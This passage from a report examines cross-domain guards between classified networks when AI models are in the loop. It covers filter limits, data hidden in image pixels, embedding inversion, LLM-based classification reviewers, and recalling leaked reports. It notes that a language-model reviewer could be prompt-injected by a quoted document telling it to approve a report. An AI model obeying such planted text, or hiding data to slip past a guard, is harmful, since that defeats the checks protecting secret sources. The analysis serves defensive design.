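B's network and the coalition network may both be Secret, but they have different readers, so the guard between them depends mainly on the release list. Australia requires specific procedures to keep nationally restricted data, including images, out of unsuitable foreign systems. Only Australian nationals may administer its gateways to Australian Eyes Only or Releasable To networks.

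The reviewer at B is not approved for X, so if the report had said that the battery left on Tuesday night, she could not have known that the time came from an intercept. A's release officer is the last person in the chain who could recognise that leak.

*Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes cross-domain security as managing risk across whole data flows, not just as an appliance between two networks. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* reports that, for new systems, six new design principles replace the NCSC's older ones, with practical templates to follow. On this approach, both the guard and A's choice of documents for the model's context are part of the protection.

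### Raise the Bar

An office of the US National Security Agency (NSA) sets security requirements for cross-domain solutions under a programme called Raise the Bar. The programme covers every such system that protects American classified information and every one sold for export, according to the NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*.

*Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024) describes the Pentagon's approval process. The NSA office updates its requirements every year and keeps a baseline list of products that have passed laboratory tests. Only listed products may connect to the department's classified networks, although Top Secret compartmented networks like A's may have a different approval process. Testers also examine each installation on site, and its accreditation must be renewed every year. Developing a new product takes at least two to five years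 and costs millions of dollars, so Adam recommends buying or modifying an existing one where possible.

Laboratory tests can show that a guard follows its rules and is hard to bypass, but not that A wrote the right rules, and Adam still lists accidental release among the risks. The detailed requirements are on government networks, so outsiders cannot judge how strict they are.

Approved products specialise in different kinds of data. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *X-ARBITOR* handles structured data, Microsoft Office documents and PDFs. ExecutiveBiz's *Everfox Unveils Updated High Speed Guard* describes a guard that handles video and tactical messages and completed its latest tests in 2026. Neither description mentions embeddings or model weights.

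Other products let people work on several networks from one device without moving files between them. ExecutiveBiz's *Everfox MESA Added to NCDSMO Baseline List* suggests using such a product when staff on one network need an AI model built on another. This would not help B's analysts, because users need clearance for the most highly classified network the product reaches.

### What a filter can check

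The guard's checks are much more informative for some kinds of output than for others.

| Output | What a filter can confirm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-format message | Every field has a permitted value, and the classification field suits the destination | A permitted value that only a secret source could have supplied |
| Free text | File format, markings, length and listed words | What a sentence implies, and where its facts came from |
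| Image | File format, dimensions and metadata | Data hidden in the pixels, and what the picture reveals about the camera |
| Embedding | The right number of values, each within the expected range | The text that the numbers represent |
| Weights | File format, and a match with an approved copy | Passages or facts that the model has memorised |

A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has 3 million colour values. Changing the last bit of each could hide 375 kilobytes of data, or about 60,000 words of text, without visibly changing the picture. Saving the picture again at lower quality would destroy most of the hidden data, but data hidden by other methods, which hold less, can survive this. The Australian Signals Directorate considers the ways of hiding data effectively unlimited. For complex files, it expects a cross-domain solution only to reduce how much data a spy can smuggle out.

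An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that software can find passages with similar meanings. An agency might ask for embeddings of another agency's reports to make them searchable, on the assumption that numbers are safer to share than words. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly from their embeddings. An embedding should therefore carry the same label as its text. A filter for listed words would find nothing in an embedding or a file of model weights. A strict reading of the Australian rule on files that filters cannot inspect would block both.

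Free text is the hardest case because it looks easy to check. A filter can search for the name of compartment X, but it would miss "The battery left on Tuesday night", which contains no suspicious word. Adding "Tuesday" to the list would block a lot of harmless text. A better filter would not solve the problem, because the right marking depends on how A learned when the battery left, and the file does not contain that information.

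The guard needs information from outside the text. A's software could sign a record of the labels of everything in the model's context, and the guard could refuse any reply whose context included X. This has the same drawbacks as marking every reply by its inputs. However, the guard can verify a signed record, while it cannot verify that a paragraph reveals nothing.

### AI as a reviewer

A language model could catch some leaks that a word list misses, such as a paraphrase of the intercept or a description of a source that omits the codename. To recognise the intercept, the model would need access to it or to detailed classification guidance, so it would have to run on A's side of the boundary. B should not see the model's explanations.

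Sariçiçek and Dener (2026), in *SACHN-DeBERTa-v3-Large*, propose using their document classifier for cross-domain transfers, among other things. They removed the visible markings from American diplomatic documents and had the classifier predict each document's classification level. It correctly classified 96.1% of leaked cables and 92.1% of a larger set of declassified records. Three general language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned for the same task, reached at most 64.5%. The study did not include the leading commercial models, which are far larger. Sariçiçek and Dener also cite an earlier test by Richter and Wrona on more than 30,000 historical NATO documents, in which the best method was 80% accurate.

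These tests measured whether a system could predict the level officials had given a document, not whether it could detect that a new paragraph exposed a particular source. They also provide little evidence about deliberate deception. In another study that Sariçiçek and Dener cite, altering individual characters cut one neural network's accuracy to 55%, while a system that included spelling correction still scored above 90%. A language model is also vulnerable to prompt injection, because a foreign document quoted in the report could contain instructions to approve the report. *OneShield* (2025), a paper on AI content filters, states that LlamaGuard, a filter built on a language model, offers no guaranteed reliability and is less effective in highly specialised fields.

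The closest public example of routine use is the State Department's review of 25-year-old cables for declassification. The department trained a model on past decisions by human reviewers. The model scores each cable from 0 (probably declassify) to 1 (probably keep secret), according to a US Department of State presentation (2024). The department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) reports that by June 2024 the model had reviewed 450,000 cables and cut the number that people had to read by 80%. People still review cables with uncertain scores and check the quality of the model's work.

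Federal News Network reported that the model was 97% as accurate as human reviewers, so if the reviewers were right in 95% of cases, the model would be right in about 92%. Mistakes with 25-year-old cables also usually matter less than mistakes with this week's intercepts. J.D. Smith, the Pentagon records official, nevertheless expected the principles behind the department's own declassification research to also apply to foreign disclosure and security review (Federal News Network).

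No public source appears to describe a language model approving live transfers between classified networks, though the Australian rules would allow an approved service to do so. In the United States, Adam notes, any change to a cross-domain solution must go through the NSA office's laboratory assessment. If the guard contained a language model, each new version of the model would need testing, which would make it harder to meet the Pentagon's aim of fielding new commercial models within 30 days.

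A safer arrangement would let the model stop a transfer but never approve one. Its mistakes could then delay a report, but not release one that the other checks would have blocked. If it wrongly stopped 5% of B's 10,000 daily replies, officers would have 500 to review. At two minutes each, the reviews would occupy about two people full-time.

### After the report arrives

Once C has the report, A depends on C's vetting, networks and staff to protect it. C may have weaker security than A, or connect the coalition network to a contractor's system that A has never examined. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a spill can spread through such connections.

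People also pass reports on. After the Manchester Arena bombing in May 2017, American officials leaked details of the investigation, and The New York Times published photographs of the evidence. British police then briefly stopped sharing information about the investigation with the United States.

Reports can lose their warnings about uncertainty, as well as their release limits, when agencies pass them on. One agency might write that one satellite picture, interpreted by a machine, shows an empty site and that the battery has probably left. A second agency's summary might keep only "has probably left", and a third's morning briefing might shorten that to "has left". A commander reading the briefing would not know that the claim rested on a machine's interpretation of one picture.

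C may also load the report into its own AI system. If C trains a model on it, the release list no longer controls who benefits from the information, because C might share the model with a country not on the list. A's agreement with C should specify whether C may use shared reports for training. A field in the label could repeat any restriction, but C's software would still have to enforce it.

Several agencies can also mistake copies of one error for independent confirmation. Suppose that a commander considers it equally likely that the battery has left or stayed. Three agencies report that it has left, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that they are correct is

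**0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) ≈ 98.5%**

If all three repeated one model's answer, the chance that it is correct would still be only 80%. The commander would think the risk of error was 1.5% when it was really 20%.

Different models can make the same mistakes, so using several helps less than it might seem. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that when two language models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one dataset. Intelligence agencies had this problem before AI. American claims about Iraq's mobile biological-weapons laboratories rested largely on one informant, codenamed Curveball, whose fabrications appeared in nearly 100 reports.

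Readers can avoid double counting if they know which sources and models each report used, but A often has to hide its sources. A could give each source a random code that stays the same across reports. C could then see that two reports shared a source, but it could also collect all the reports from that source and start to work out what it was. C could instead ask A whether particular reports are independent, which would reveal less.

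### Recalling a report

Suppose A discovers that an earlier report to C did include Tuesday night. A uses its transfer logs to find the recipients, then asks them to isolate the report, trace any copies and delete them. The search has to cover mailboxes, backups, printed copies, search indexes, prompt logs and the saved memories of AI assistants. C also has to check whether anyone passed the report on or used it to train a model.

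Even if recipients are careful, at least one will probably miss something. If 40 people have copies and each has a 95% chance of deleting every trace, the chance that all the copies disappear is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. Recipients also remember what they read, and a recall can't recover a copy that a spy has already taken. A recall notice can do further harm if it identifies the sensitive sentence, because C then learns which detail came from a secret source. The sender should identify the report by number and ask for all of it back.

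When a report is wrong, deleting it may leave its conclusion in other people's work, so A has to send a correction and find the later reports that relied on it. In May 2002, the US Defense Intelligence Agency issued a notice that another informant on Iraq's mobile laboratories was a fabricator. The agency did not recall his reporting, which still appeared in that October's national intelligence estimate and in Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations the following February. If a partner has trained a model on the report, the false claim may also be in the model's weights, and a correction in the document store will not remove it from there.

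### The cost of withholding

Withholding a report can also lead to deaths. In January 2000, the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had an American visa. In March it learned that his associate Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Neither man was on a watchlist until late August 2001, and both helped hijack the aircraft that hit the Pentagon on 11 September. The official commission on the attacks concluded in 2004 that detaining them could have derailed the plot.

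This is strong evidence that withholding can be disastrous, but one case chosen with hindsight does not show how often this happens. The trade press does not show it either. ExecutiveBiz, for instance, asserts that fragmented data delays decisions but gives no figures. Wider sharing has also done damage. In 2010, Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables from the Secret network and gave them to WikiLeaks. The State Department responded by cutting off that network's access to its cable database.

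Slow official routes create security risks because people look for other ways to move files. DISA (2025), the Pentagon's network agency, describes staff burning CDs to move data between unclassified and classified systems before it gained approval for a cross-domain solution. Discs can carry malicious code or the wrong files, and Adam says one reason to use an approved system is to reduce such spills.

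For urgent cases, A and C could agree in advance on a fixed-format warning that gives the area to avoid and the period, but no reason. A guard could check every field, and an officer could release the warning within minutes. C's ships could then avoid the battery's new position without C learning about the intercept, although an enemy who saw them turn might guess that someone had warned them.
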